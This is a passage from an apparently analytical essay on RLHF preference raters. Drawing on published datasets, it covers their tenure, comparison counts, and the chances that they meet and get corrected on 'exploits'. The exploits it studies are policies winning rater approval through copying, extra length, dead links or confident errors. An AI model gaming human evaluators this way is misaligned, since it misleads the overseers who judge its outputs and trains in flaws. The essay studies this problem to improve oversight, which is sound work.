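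Outsourcing firms have made comparable cuts when clients withdrew. Sama, which employed people in Nairobi to train Meta's AI systems, announced in April 2026 that it was laying off more than 1,000 workers after Meta ended its contract. One of them told Arends that Meta had emptied the workers' task queues two months earlier, on the night a Swedish newspaper published an exposé about Meta's smart glasses. By November Sama was shutting down, according to Perrigo (2026), *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*. In October 2026 Innodata, an American data firm, dismissed nearly 550 employees in India, according to Business Today's *They logged in for a normal Monday*. Employees in the Philippines described a Zoom call in which the company fired raters, quality experts and team leads. Innodata had not confirmed the numbers in either country.

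Cuts of this kind don't favour the best workers. An Innodata termination email gave the "ramp-down of the business assignment" as the reason and said that individual performance played no part. A worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that people at another employer also lost their jobs "no matter if you did a good or bad job". If a few raters on such a team had learned to resist an exploit, the firm would have let them go with everyone else. Losing quality experts and team leads matters too, since they might have noticed the exploit and warned a new group.

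These news reports describe large, sudden departures. Teams that work for years without incident rarely make the news, so we can't tell from these reports how often raters stay only a short time.

### From general crowds to experts

Developers increasingly want raters who know a subject. When xAI cut its general tutors, it said it would increase tenfold its team of specialists in fields such as science, medicine and finance. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes start-ups that pay white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models. Hiring specialists makes sense for exploits that depend on a rater's ignorance. A microbiologist comparing the two answers about cooked rice would probably know about the toxin and reject the confident answer without practice.

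The effect on tenure is harder to establish because nobody has published a comparison of how long experts and generalists stay, but several things suggest that experts work for shorter spells. A developer that wants tax lawyers to judge answers about one country's tax rules may have no other work for them once it has enough judgments. Experts are also more likely to have another career. Among Outlier annotators with full-time jobs, nearly three quarters spent fewer than 20 hours a week on annotation. Yang found that highly qualified workers in richer countries could earn A$400 to A$800 an hour on specialist tasks, but that these tasks were rare and hard to get.

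However, if data workers leave mainly because they earn too little, as Yang's interviews suggest, well-paid experts have more reason to return for another project. Firms also have a reason to rehire specialists they have already found and tested, and xAI's plan to hire specialists for its own team could give them steadier work than a marketplace would. Experts most likely work in short bursts, perhaps with long gaps, while staying registered with a firm for some time. A survey that asked only when they had joined would make them look like long-serving raters.

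A rater's qualifications don't always determine what she judges. A worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the firm had recruited experts in particular areas of biology, then given them nearly the same work as people without advanced degrees. According to their survey report, Google used to encourage raters to skip specialised answers they lacked the expertise to judge, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. Under that policy, even an expert could spend much of her time on subjects where she was as easy to fool as anyone else.

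### Time on a platform and time on one exploit

A rater who spends a year on a platform may work on any one kind of output for only part of that time. The relevant period is usually her time on one task with one model or a series of closely related ones.

AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a worker, John, who did only about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training in his first three months on a platform. He prepared for a project that never started and had long pauses between tasks. He was still on the platform's system when he spoke to the organisation, though he had lost interest in it. A survey could record his tenure as three months or more, but he had done less than one full-time week of paid work, which may have covered more than one task.

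Employees with steady hours can have the same problem. A GlobalLogic rater told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that she had become skilled at evaluating a language model's answers for accuracy, tone and relevance. Her employer then changed her tasks without warning, and she stayed in the job but began doing completely different work each day that made little use of those skills. The survey doesn't show how many others have had this experience, but 83% of respondents said that at least once a month they received tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for.

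Tenure can also understate experience. Some of the workers in the union's interviews had used several platforms, and a worker who moves to a new one starts again at zero tenure but keeps what they have learned. Whether those skills are useful there depends on the exploit. Checking quotations or testing programs with awkward inputs helps on any project where the time limit allows it. Recognising one model's habit of padding its answers with a certain kind of closing summary may be useless on a project that uses another model.

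Developers don't publish how long a rating project keeps the same raters or how often they change the model during that time, so public figures can only show how much a rater's time with one model might vary. A rater who works the union survey's median hours (29 a week) for its median duration (a year) does about 1,500 hours. One who works 15 hours a week on a hypothetical six-week project does 90. If the developer replaces the model halfway through that project, she has 45 hours to learn any trick specific to the first model.

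## How many comparisons each rater makes and how often one exploit appears

A rater who spends 45 hours on one version of a model makes 900 comparisons if each takes three minutes, and 270 if each takes ten. Papers that describe preference datasets rarely give the number of comparisons each person made, but several include enough information to estimate it.

### Counts from published datasets

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, collected its early data. Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two responses at each turn, and chose one of them. A conversation usually produced about four comparisons, and the total was roughly 162,000. Workers looked for the more helpful response in 118,000 of these, and in the other 44,000 they tried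 to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response.

When the team reviewed its workforce, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data. If that share held for the whole project, they averaged about 6,500 comparisons each. It may not have held, because the team also hired people through Upwork and the mix of workers kept changing. The same share of the first phase's 86,000 comparisons is about 3,400 each. Both estimates slightly understate the work done, because the team left out comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference.

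Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts from a team of about 40 raters, or about 825 rankings each if they split the prompts evenly, with one rater per prompt. Each ranking yields many pairwise comparisons, but raters judge a prompt's outputs together, so the number of rankings better measures their experience. The same team also wrote example answers and evaluated finished models, so some members may have ranked very few prompts.

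*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), from an earlier OpenAI project that trained models to summarise Reddit posts, reports 64,832 comparisons between pairs of summaries. Twenty-one labelers answered a voluntary survey about their backgrounds, so there were at least 21 labelers, and they made at most about 3,100 comparisons each on average.

Each rater made far fewer comparisons in a dataset that Meta built to capture differences between people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in five countries, or about 65 per person on average.

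| Dataset | Raters | Comparisons | Average per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's assistant data, most prolific workers only | about 20 | about 130,000 | about 6,500 |
| OpenAI's Reddit summaries | at least 21 | 64,832 | at most 3,100 |
| InstructGPT | about 40 | about 33,000 rankings | about 825 |
| Meta's Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | about 65 |

The average is a fair description of Meta's dataset, where the median person made 67 comparisons, although one participant held 249 conversations against a median of 26. Elsewhere the work is divided far less evenly. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) reports that a small number of power users contributed a significant proportion of a dataset gathered by an open-source community.

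When a few people do most of the work, the average number of comparisons per rater can be far from what any rater actually did. Suppose 200 other people produced the remaining 20% of Anthropic's data. The average across all 220 would be about 740 comparisons, but 20 people would have made about 6,500 each and the other 200 about 160 each. Most raters in this example would have little experience, but 80% of the comparisons would come from the 20 who end up with a lot. Because a reward model learns from the comparisons, those 20 would influence it most, although they too made their early choices as beginners.

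*ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on training reward models with less data, uses the MultiPref dataset, in which four people judged each of 10,461 pairs. Picking comparisons at random could have left only one from some annotators, which the researchers considered unrealistic, so they selected annotators instead and kept each person's comparisons together.

Raters on newer commercial projects may each make fewer comparisons than Anthropic's did in 2022. If a project divided a million comparisons evenly among 10,000 contractors, the number some OpenAI projects reportedly had, each would make 100.

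### From comparisons to encounters

The number of times a rater can expect to meet an exploit is

encounters = N × p

where N is the number of comparisons she makes and p is the share of them in which the exploit is present and could change her choice. Suppose p is 5%. A rater who makes 2,000 comparisons can expect 100 encounters, or ten a week over ten weeks. Someone who votes five times on a public site such as compar:IA can expect 0.25, and has a 77% chance of meeting the exploit in none of the five votes. The site as a whole could gather thousands of encounters without giving any one voter enough to learn from.

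At the same 5% rate, Anthropic's most prolific workers would each have encountered the exploit about 325 times, an average InstructGPT contractor about 40 times, and an average participant in Meta's study about three times. The first two groups would have had plenty of chances to notice a pattern if someone had told them when they chose wrongly.

The 5% figure for p is an assumption, and none of the papers behind these counts measures it. To measure p, researchers would have to know the exploit already, find every comparison that contains it and work out whether it could have changed the rater's choice. p could be much lower than 5%. If it were 0.1%, even a rater who made 6,500 comparisons would encounter the exploit only six or seven times.

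Varied work lowers p, because many exploits appear only in certain tasks. An invented quotation can mislead a rater about a passage only if the task includes a passage. In the InstructGPT ranking data, 8.7% of the prompts from API users involved summarising a supplied text, answering questions about it or extracting information from it. A contractor who did 825 rankings with that mix would have done about 72 such tasks. If invented evidence could have tipped her choice in one in 20 of them, she would have seen it three or four times.

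Raters sometimes influence the mix of conversations they judge. Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote their own messages to the model. Bai and colleagues discouraged repetition and suspected that people who had done the task many times might drift towards more esoteric conversations. These workers might see a wider range of exploits but each one less often.

### Why an exploit in every output teaches nothing

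For a comparison between two outputs, p depends on how often the policy uses the exploit and how much the exploit sways the rater:

p = 2q(1 − q) × d

Here q is the share of the policy's outputs that contain the exploit. If the two outputs are independent, 2q(1 − q) is the chance that exactly one of them contains it. The last term, d, is the share of those mixed pairs in which the exploit could change the choice. A p of 5% could come from a powerful exploit that appears in 2.6% of outputs and could change the choice in every mixed pair, or from a weak one that appears in half of outputs and could change the choice in one mixed pair in ten.

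Mixed pairs are most common when half of the outputs contain the exploit, and they make up only about 4% of pairs when q is 2% or 98%. A rater therefore sees few mixed pairs both when the policy has barely discovered an exploit and when it uses the exploit nearly all the time, as in the rice example. In the second case, the reward model also learns almost nothing about whether she likes the exploit.

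The share of responses that contain an exploit, q, can change quickly during training. In the 2019 summarisation study, GPT-2 began its summary with the source's first three words in 1.3% of Reddit summaries and 10.4% of news summaries before training. The trained policy did so in 28.3% and 77.6%. Pairs in which only one summary copies could therefore have risen from 2.6% to 41% for Reddit posts, and from 19% to 35% for news articles. All four percentages are upper limits, because copying is more common for some texts than others, and two summaries of the same text will tend to either both copy or both not copy.

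Showing raters more outputs at once helps when an exploit is rare. If it appears in 5% of outputs, about 10% of pairs contain both an exploit and an ordinary answer, compared with 19% of sets of four and 37% of sets of nine. InstructGPT's contractors ranked four to nine outputs at a time, so they were more likely to see a rare exploit next to an ordinary answer than people who judged the same number of pairs.

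The value of d is harder to estimate. Bai and colleagues report that crowdworkers often preferred responses with dead web links, although their instructions said that "lying isn't helpful". The researchers had not expected workers to do much fact-checking, and they describe a dead link as probably one of the simplest lies to debunk. When only one response had a dead link, the link could lead the worker to choose that response. If both had dead links, the worker had to choose on some other basis.

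An exploit that works only on the reward model has a d near zero. As Anthropic's models trained, crowdworkers liked them better, but not by the amounts the reward model predicted, partly because the new outputs differed from those the reward model was trained on.

Developers can't count on a mixture of models to produce mixed pairs. Zhang and colleagues measured the values expressed in 21 models' answers, such as whether they leaned towards religious tradition or secular reasoning. When a model wrote four answers to the same prompt, in most cases none of the four leaned towards tradition. Standard training methods could not learn people's preferences on this point even from an existing dataset of responses from 21 models, because the responses were too alike.

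The remedy tested was to ask one model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with at least one traditional response rose from 15% to 60%. The same technique could be used to show raters exploits on purpose, though this test varied values instead. A developer worried about confident errors could ask for a confident and a cautious answer to each question, and p would rise sharply. That works only for exploits the developer already suspects.

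### Offline, online and batched collection

In offline collection, raters judge outputs only from the model that training starts with, so they see an exploit as often as that model produces it. If the exploit first appears during optimisation, they never see it, however many comparisons they make.

In online collection, raters judge the policy's outputs while training is changing it. Ziegler and colleagues used this method for summaries. They trained a reward model on an initial set of labels, then retrained it 19 times as more arrived. The number of labels they required at each point followed a formula:

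labels(t) = L₀ + (L − L₀) × (1 − (1 − t)²)

Here t is the fraction of policy training completed, L₀ is the initial number of labels and L is the final number. Under this formula, the team had collected 75% of the labels that came after the initial set by halfway through training. Labelers therefore saw more of the policy's early outputs than its late ones, and copying had had the most time to spread in the late ones.

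Some of the 2019 comparisons were well suited to showing labelers a copied summary next to one in new words. To check progress, the team regularly showed labelers two summaries from the original model beside two from the current policy, and added their choices to the training data. But many other comparisons used only the current policy's outputs, which were often similar.

Online collection seemed to help with summaries. Labelers preferred the online policy's summaries to an offline policy's for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. For simpler tasks, such as continuing a story in a cheerful tone, the two methods did about equally well. The summary result calls for caution because the labelers judging the policies came from the same pool whose habits the online policy had learned. Ziegler and colleagues warned that such a test gives policies an incentive to exploit quirks of the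 labelling process.

They recommended a compromise called batched collection, which OpenAI then adopted. Raters judge a large set of outputs, the developer trains a reward model and a policy, and the new policy supplies some of the outputs for the next set. Stiennon and colleagues list which models wrote the summaries used to train each of their reward models, so subtracting each list from the next gives the make-up of every new batch.

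| New labels for | Comparisons | At least one output from an RL-trained policy | Both outputs from the same RL-trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reward model | 10,790 | 0% | 0% |
| Second | 31,124 | 0% | 0% |
| Third | 5,231 | 50% | 0% |
| Fourth | 17,687 | 68% | 49% |

Across the project, only about 23% of comparisons included a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Another 15% included a summary that was optimised more mildly, by having the original model write many summaries and the reward model pick the best. The remaining 63% or so contained only summaries by people or by models that had not yet been optimised against a reward model. InstructGPT's data was skewed in a similar way.

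A labeler who left after the second batch would have judged no summaries from an RL-trained policy, even if she had made 2,000 comparisons. A labeler who joined for the fourth batch would have seen them in two out of three comparisons. The project's average doesn't show this difference, and a labeler's total N is a poor guide to how often she saw such summaries unless we also know when she worked.

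In nearly half of the comparisons in the fourth batch, both summaries came from the same trained policy. If that policy used an exploit in almost every summary, these comparisons would rarely have let the labeler choose a summary without it, unlike comparisons with a summary by a person or an earlier model. These comparisons were also among the hardest. Labelers and researchers chose the same summary about 65% of the time when the least proficient labelers judged the hardest comparisons, and about 85% of the time when the best labelers judged the easiest.

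### Exploits that change between rounds

If raters learn to resist an exploit, they choose against it, the next reward model scores it lower, and the next policy uses it less. The share of outputs containing the exploit, q, then falls, so raters see it less often and get less practice. If raters fail to resist it, q may rise until nearly every output contains the exploit, and few comparisons include one output with it and one without. In either case, raters may have only a short time to practise on one exploit, and the policy may meanwhile have found another.

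The exploit changed from copying to length between OpenAI's two summarisation projects, though the projects also used different models and labelers. The 2019 policy won approval mainly by copying. In the 2020 project, Stiennon and colleagues measured the share of a summary's consecutive word pairs that also appeared in the same order in the Reddit post. This share was 46% and 53% for their trained policies, and 61% to 76% for models with no summarisation training. The trained policies had instead learned to write longer summaries, within a limit of 48 tokens. Length explained about a third of the larger policy's advantage over the model it started from.

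Length was not purely an exploit, because a longer summary can cover more of the post, and labelers still preferred the larger policy's summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time after the researchers adjusted for length. But a labeler who could only spot copied sentences would have had little protection against giving longer summaries too much credit.

Any of three changes could account for the decline in copying, so the decline doesn't prove that labelers had learned anything. The 2020 policies started from a model already trained to imitate human-written summaries, which had reduced copying in 2019 too. When Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 this way before reinforcement learning, the resulting policy copied whole sentences 6% of the time on Reddit posts and 30% on news articles, far less than the policy without that training. The 2020 team had also changed its instructions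 and worked much more closely with labelers.

Early in one Anthropic project, many policies gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to training too hard for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, and partly fixed it by using more helpfulness prompts. This made the response rarer without requiring raters to learn to dislike it, and any rater who had learned to spot it would have had less use for that skill afterwards.

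Raters may have little time between changes to the model they judge. Anthropic's raters first judged a model that had been taught to imitate the effect of a helpful prompt, then responses that a reward model had selected, usually from 16 candidates. In the last phase, they made 22,000 comparisons of responses from RLHF policies, which the team updated roughly once a week for about five weeks. The team often offered responses from several versions at once, partly because reinforcement learning makes a policy's outputs less varied. This should have produced more mixed pairs than showing only the newest version.

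The comparisons also became harder to predict. A reward model trained on all three phases agreed with the crowdworkers on 74% of held-out comparisons from the first phase, 70% from the second and 67% from the third. Bai and colleagues took this to mean that good responses are harder to tell apart than mediocre ones. We can't tell from this drop whether exploits became more or less common, because agreement could fall either when workers chose between equally good answers or when a new trick divided them.

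If about 20 people still did 80% of the work in the last phase, each made about 176 comparisons a week. With p at 5%, each would have encountered an exploit about nine times a week. By the end, each would have seen an exploit that survived every update about 44 times. If each update had instead replaced one exploit with another, they would have had about nine chances to learn each one, and what they learned would have been of no use after the next update. Bai and colleagues did not track individual exploits from week to week, so we can't determine from their data which case is closer to what the workers experienced.

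## What raters are told about their mistakes

A rater can see an exploit many times and learn nothing about it if nobody tells her when she has fallen for it. However she hears about a mistake, somebody first has to decide that her choice was one. Preference data seldom comes with a definitive right answer, so the accuracy of a correction depends on that person's judgment.

| How the rater hears | Who decides what counts as an error | Why an exploit could go unnoticed |
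|---|---|---|
| Explained answers during onboarding | Researchers or project staff, in advance | They didn't know about it when they chose the examples |
| Gold questions | Whoever fixed the answers | The questions are older than the exploit, or the answers favour it |
| Comparison with other raters | The majority of those who judged the same item | Most of them fell for it |
| Review by a senior worker | The reviewer | The reviewer fell for it too |
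| Discussion with researchers | The researchers, after hearing the rater's reasons | Nobody thought to raise it |

*Users as Annotators* (2025), a paper on collecting preferences from ordinary chatbot users, lists retraining the annotators and filtering out the bad data as two common responses to poor annotations. Filtering improves the data, but only retraining teaches the raters anything. Platforms face a similar choice with gold questions, the test items hidden among a rater's ordinary tasks. Explaining one to a rater reveals that it was a test, and she may recognise it next time or describe it to colleagues.

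### The fullest documented case

In OpenAI's 2020 project on summarising Reddit posts, Stiennon and colleagues tried to avoid the mismatch between researchers and labelers in the 2019 project, whose labelers had rewarded copying. Before writing the instructions and hiring a large team, the researchers made many comparisons themselves, hired a few labelers and discussed their disagreements with them.

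New labelers did paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept only labelers who met a minimum standard for speed and agreement with the researchers.

In the main phase, labelers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the original post, which brought out ambiguities they might have missed after reading it. Other labelers also judged 10% to 20% of each labeler's items, so the researchers could measure agreement and show labelers where they had disagreed. The researchers answered questions in a chat room, held office hours and sometimes arranged video calls to discuss disagreements. They paid by the hour, so labelers lost no pay by stopping to discuss a hard case. They kept good labelers for the whole project and fired the lowest performers.

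In the part of the data that researchers had labelled most, labelers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons and researchers agreed with each other on 73%, a difference within the margin of error. The labelers had therefore learned the task about as well as the researchers could define it, but a labeler who disagreed with a researcher was not necessarily wrong. Researchers agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed with one another. Hearing the reasons for a choice seems to settle many disagreements that a score alone would not.

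It is less clear that this feedback taught labelers to resist exploits, since length still accounted for part of the trained policy's advantage. The instructions asked for short summaries but ranked concision fifth in importance among six qualities. A labeler who preferred a longer summary because it covered more of the post was following the instructions, and a researcher applying the same instructions had little reason to correct her. The team found the effect of length by adjusting for it statistically across many comparisons.

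In OpenAI's next summarisation project, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) asked labelers to imagine that each summary had a budget equal to its own length, and to choose the summary that used its budget better. Many of these labelers had worked on the Reddit project. This time, length had no significant effect on judged quality. The new project also used different texts and models, so the instruction may not fully explain the result, but this is the clearest documented case of a team measuring a bias and then telling its raters how to avoid it.

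Wu and colleagues also often had a second labeler give detailed feedback on a finished task, and let the first labeler respond. This kind of review can miss errors when both people work from the same material. The model summarised short sections of a book, then summarised those summaries, and so on until it had covered the whole book. Labelers had to judge each summary only against the text the model had received. If a lower summary contained an invented event, a higher one that repeated it counted as accurate, and the second labeler had no more reason to object than the first.

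### Screening, and trust in intuition

OpenAI did much of its quality control for InstructGPT before the work began. Candidates flagged sensitive content and ranked model outputs, and the researchers aimed for about 75% agreement with their own labels on both tasks. The researchers also scored candidates' written answers to sensitive prompts out of seven and asked which topics or cultural groups the candidates felt able to judge. They gave feedback during the project too, but described it in much less detail than the screening.

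A screening test can select people who already resist a known exploit, but it can't teach them about one that appears later. It may not make raters more consistent either. InstructGPT's screened labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, compared with about 77% for a separate group hired without the test to see whether the results held for other people.

The definition of an error also changed during the InstructGPT project. The team told labelers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A labeler who had learned to forgive small inaccuracies in useful answers would have had to stop doing so.

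In 2022, Anthropic instead let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful, hoping that a large, varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller one that researchers had checked closely. The team guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also be good judges of its answers. It therefore spot-checked workers' writing rather than their choices between answers, and kept working with those whose dialogues were varied and sophisticated. It also ran a Slack channel for them, mainly so that they could raise problems and the team could make sure their pay was fair.

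Anthropic's researchers later compared their own choices with the crowdworkers' on about 320 items and found about 63% agreement, a poor result compared with OpenAI's. The tasks differed, though, and the researchers suspected that these items were unusually hard. Because they measured agreement afterwards, the comparison could not have helped the workers while they were choosing. The team also checked the workers' writing, but those checks would not have shown the workers that, for example, preferring answers with dead links was a mistake.

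The reward model trained on these choices agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. A reward model averages over many people, so one worker's careless choices have little effect on it, but it still learns mistakes that most workers make.

### What workers on platforms report

In public accounts of quality control on commercial platforms, workers mostly describe penalties, such as the suspensions reported in the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity. A suspended rater knows that something was wrong, but she can't learn to recognise an exploit unless she also knows which choice was wrong and why.

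Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk can receive even less information. Stanford Social Innovation Review describes a client called AI Insights that posted more than 70,000 tasks, then rejected all the work of many workers without giving a reason. Those workers received no pay and their approval ratings fell, which matters because most clients won't accept anyone rated below 99%. The tasks may not have involved comparing AI outputs, but a preference rater on a similar platform could face the same treatment.

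GlobalLogic reportedly required raters to be 97% accurate, but it is unclear what the firm was measuring. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other on only 73% of summary comparisons, so nobody could reliably reach 97% on work of that kind. The target may have covered tasks with clearer answers. If it covered open-ended comparisons, raters would have had to guess what the reviewer would choose, which is a different skill from spotting bad answers.

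Data firms employ people, such as Innodata's quality experts, to review raters' work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), from Imperial College London and Meta, describes current practice as relying on "an honor code or some cumbersome expert-based checking". The paper does not survey firms, so this is the judgment of people who know the field.

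### Gold questions for preferences

Gold questions work well when every item has a correct label, as in sorting pictures of cats and dogs. For preferences, the platform has to find comparisons on which careful raters would almost always agree. Liu and colleagues add that these items must look like the rest of the work, since raters who recognise them will be careful only on those items.

They propose using a reward model to find such items. The model predicts the chance that a person would prefer one answer, and the items with predictions furthest from 50% become gold questions, perhaps after experts check them. On most of the six datasets they tested, the reward model agreed with people more than 90% of the time on the tenth of items it was most certain about. A rater needs to see between a few dozen and a hundred gold questions, because people can learn to game a small set.

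In an experiment with 90 annotators on Prolific, a site that recruits people for studies, the researchers compared these realistic gold questions with obvious attention checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. They divided annotators into those who got every test item right and those who missed at least one, and measured each group's accuracy on the other comparisons. The gap was wider with the gold questions, so these better identified careful annotators. The researchers were testing a way to decide who deserves a bonus, and did not measure whether anyone learned from a missed item.

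This method is poorly suited to teaching raters about exploits. If 70% of raters fall for an exploit and the reward model predicts their choices well, it will give the worse answer a 70% chance of winning. That is too uncertain for the pair to become a gold question when other pairs reach 95%. If nearly all raters fall for it, the pair may well qualify, but with the worse answer marked as correct. Experts checking the items could catch the error if they see through the exploit themselves.

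Any set of gold questions can go out of date as the policy changes. A set written before training started contains the errors that earlier models made. If the policy later learns to invent statistics, the set won't test for that, and a rater could answer every gold question correctly while approving invented statistics in the rest of her work. Someone would have to notice the new exploit, find or write examples of it, and decide the correct answers before it could be added, and by then the policy may have changed again.

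### Monitoring raters without a right answer

Researchers have also tried to assess raters without an answer key. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated how many of a rater's comparisons an expert would have to inspect to tell a careful rater from one who sometimes clicks at random. On three of the four preference datasets they examined, the expert would need to inspect between 100 and 500, even under optimistic assumptions, because most pairs were close calls. If a rater makes 1,000 comparisons a week, a weekly check could mean inspecting several hundred of them. The researchers point out that a company that could afford this could have the experts do the rating instead, but would then need a way to assess the experts.

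They suggest showing raters some items twice and checking whether they make the same choice. If a rater pays attention to a share η of items and chooses at random on the rest, the chance that two choices match is

P(same choice) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ allows for a careful rater who changes her mind. With δ at 0.1, a rater who always pays attention gives matching answers 95% of the time, and one who pays attention to 80% of items does so 86% of the time. The method needs no expert, and for spotting carelessness it outperformed expert inspection over a wide range of sample sizes.

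Checking whether a rater makes the same choice twice cannot detect an exploit that fools careful raters. Someone who prefers the confident answer about rice both times passes. In the model behind the method, a fully attentive rater's choices follow the preferences of the whole population, including any shared bias. The method could even count learning against a rater. If she chooses the confident answer in her second week, finds out about the toxin and chooses the hedged answer in her eighth, her choices don't match.

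Expert inspection can give an odd result too. In the same model, the chance that a rater agrees with the expert on an item is

P(agree) = 1/2 + 2η(p − 1/2)(pₑ − 1/2)

where p is the chance that an attentive rater picks a given answer and pₑ is the chance that the expert does. Suppose an attentive rater picks the exploit 70% of the time and the expert never does. The attentive rater agrees with the expert on 30% of such items, and someone clicking at random agrees on 50%. On these items, the random clicker looks like the better rater. A reviewer who saw only the agreement rates might warn the attentive rater about carelessness, when her actual problem is that she trusts a confident tone.

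Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of survey research showing that people often answer questions on which they have no settled opinion. They recommend testing whether raters give the same answer at different times, with different wording and in a different order. They also found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

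Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency tests miss raters who steadily apply the wrong standard. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", or always takes length as a sign of quality, will look perfectly reliable. They suggest finding such raters by comparing how different groups respond to the same items and by asking annotators how they interpret the criteria. Asking for reasons is probably more useful for exploits, since a rater who writes "this one cites a study" has told the reviewer what to check.

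### When most raters make the same mistake

Comparing raters with each other catches mistakes when their errors are independent. In the Reddit project, on items that several people had judged, a single labeler agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority choice of three labelers agreed 77%. When one labeler made a mistake, the other two usually outvoted it.

When most raters make the same error, adding votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If each rater independently has a 70% chance of falling for an exploit, the majority of three raters falls for it 78% of the time, and the majority of five 84%. If the platform uses the majority of its whole workforce as its answer key, the key is wrong on nearly every such item, and the 30% of choices that resisted the exploit count as errors.

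Review by a single colleague has a similar problem. The table shows what would happen in 100 checked encounters if the reviewer came from the same pool as the rater and was just as likely to be fooled.

| | Reviewer falls for the exploit (70%) | Reviewer sees through it (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rater falls for it (70%) | 49 times, the rater hears that her wrong choice was right | 21 times, the rater hears correctly that she was wrong |
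| Rater sees through it (30%) | 21 times, the rater hears that her right choice was wrong | 9 times, the rater hears that her right choice was right |

Raters receive as many false corrections as sound ones. Including confirmations, 70 of the 100 messages favour the exploit. This is a wicked learning environment in Hogarth's sense, because the feedback is often misleading. A senior reviewer would do better only if they had knowledge or checking time that the raters lacked.

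Agreement targets could also remove raters who resist exploits. Suppose two raters each match the majority on 77% of ordinary comparisons, and 5% of the project's comparisons contain an exploit that the majority favours. A rater who always chooses the exploit would match the majority 78% of the time, while one who never does would match it 73% of the time. If the platform dropped everyone below 75%, it would drop only the second rater. OpenAI used that cutoff for InstructGPT but measured agreement with researchers, who might have recognised the exploit.

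Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI found that leaving out labelers with poorer agreement did not improve the reward model trained on the Reddit data, so low agreement is a weak reason to discard someone's work. They also checked for drift by regularly asking labelers to choose between human-written summaries and an early model's, and the share who preferred each stayed about the same. This was a useful check for changes in standards, but it could not show whether labelers were getting better or worse at resisting the exploits of a policy trained on their choices, because neither kind of summary came from such a policy.

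### How many corrections a rater can expect

Adding the chance of correction to the earlier calculation gives

corrected encounters = N × p × c

where N × p is the number of encounters, as before, and c is the share of them that someone who sees through the exploit checks and reports back to the rater. If she has 100 encounters in 2,000 comparisons and c is 5%, she can expect five corrected encounters, or one every two weeks over a ten-week project.

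Five corrections is an upper estimate, because it assumes she chose wrongly every time someone checked. If she falls for the exploit 70% of the time, she will on average be corrected 3.5 times and told she was right 1.5 times.

No developer has published a value for c, which depends on how often someone checks the comparison, sees through the exploit and tells the rater. If a reviewer checks 15% of a rater's comparisons (the middle of the range for OpenAI's shared pool), sees through the exploit one time in three and always tells her, c is 5%. If only half of those reports reach her, c is 2.5%. If nobody on the project has noticed the exploit, c is zero, however many comparisons they check.

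The table applies different values of c to the raters in the datasets described earlier, still assuming that 5% of comparisons are encounters. Only the comparison counts come from real projects.

| Rater | Encounters | Corrected if c is 1% | Corrected if c is 5% | Corrected if c is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's most prolific workers | about 325 | 3 | 16 | 65 |
| Rater with 2,000 comparisons | 100 | 1 | 5 | 20 |
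| Average InstructGPT contractor | about 40 | 0.4 | 2 | 8 |
| Average participant in Meta's study | about 3 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.6 |

The prolific workers could have gained the most from regular correction, but Anthropic didn't design its spot-checks of their writing to provide it. If each encounter with an exploit has a 1% chance of leading to a correction, a rater with 100 encounters has a 37% chance of never being corrected.

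Raising c by checking more comparisons at random takes a lot of reviewer time. To check 5% of a rater's 2,000 comparisons, a reviewer must look at 100, and 95 of those probably won't contain the exploit. At ten minutes each, the reviewer spends almost 17 hours per rater to make five corrections. A team that already knew about the exploit could search for the 100 comparisons that contain it and check them all in the same time. A program can easily find copied sentences or extra bold text, but subtle errors of reasoning are much harder to search for.

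Frequent changes to the model reduce the number of corrected encounters further. If each weekly update in the last phase of Anthropic's project had replaced one exploit with another, workers would have had a week with each. A prolific worker with about nine encounters a week and c at 5% could then have expected 0.45 corrected encounters per exploit, with a 63% chance of none.

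## Whether practice with correction teaches people to spot misleading output

No published study appears to track whether preference raters get better at spotting a particular exploit with experience. Such a study would show raters outputs containing a known exploit, tell some of them when they had chosen wrongly, and measure how often the exploit still worked after five, twenty or a hundred corrections. Wen and colleagues measured how often wrong outputs fooled people, but not whether the same people were fooled less often over time.

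The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people learned skills other than resisting exploits, such as telling AI text from human text, writing product reviews, finding a rare object in a cluttered picture and ignoring fraudulent emails. These experiments give only a rough idea of how many corrections people need and when corrections do little good.

### Telling AI text from human text

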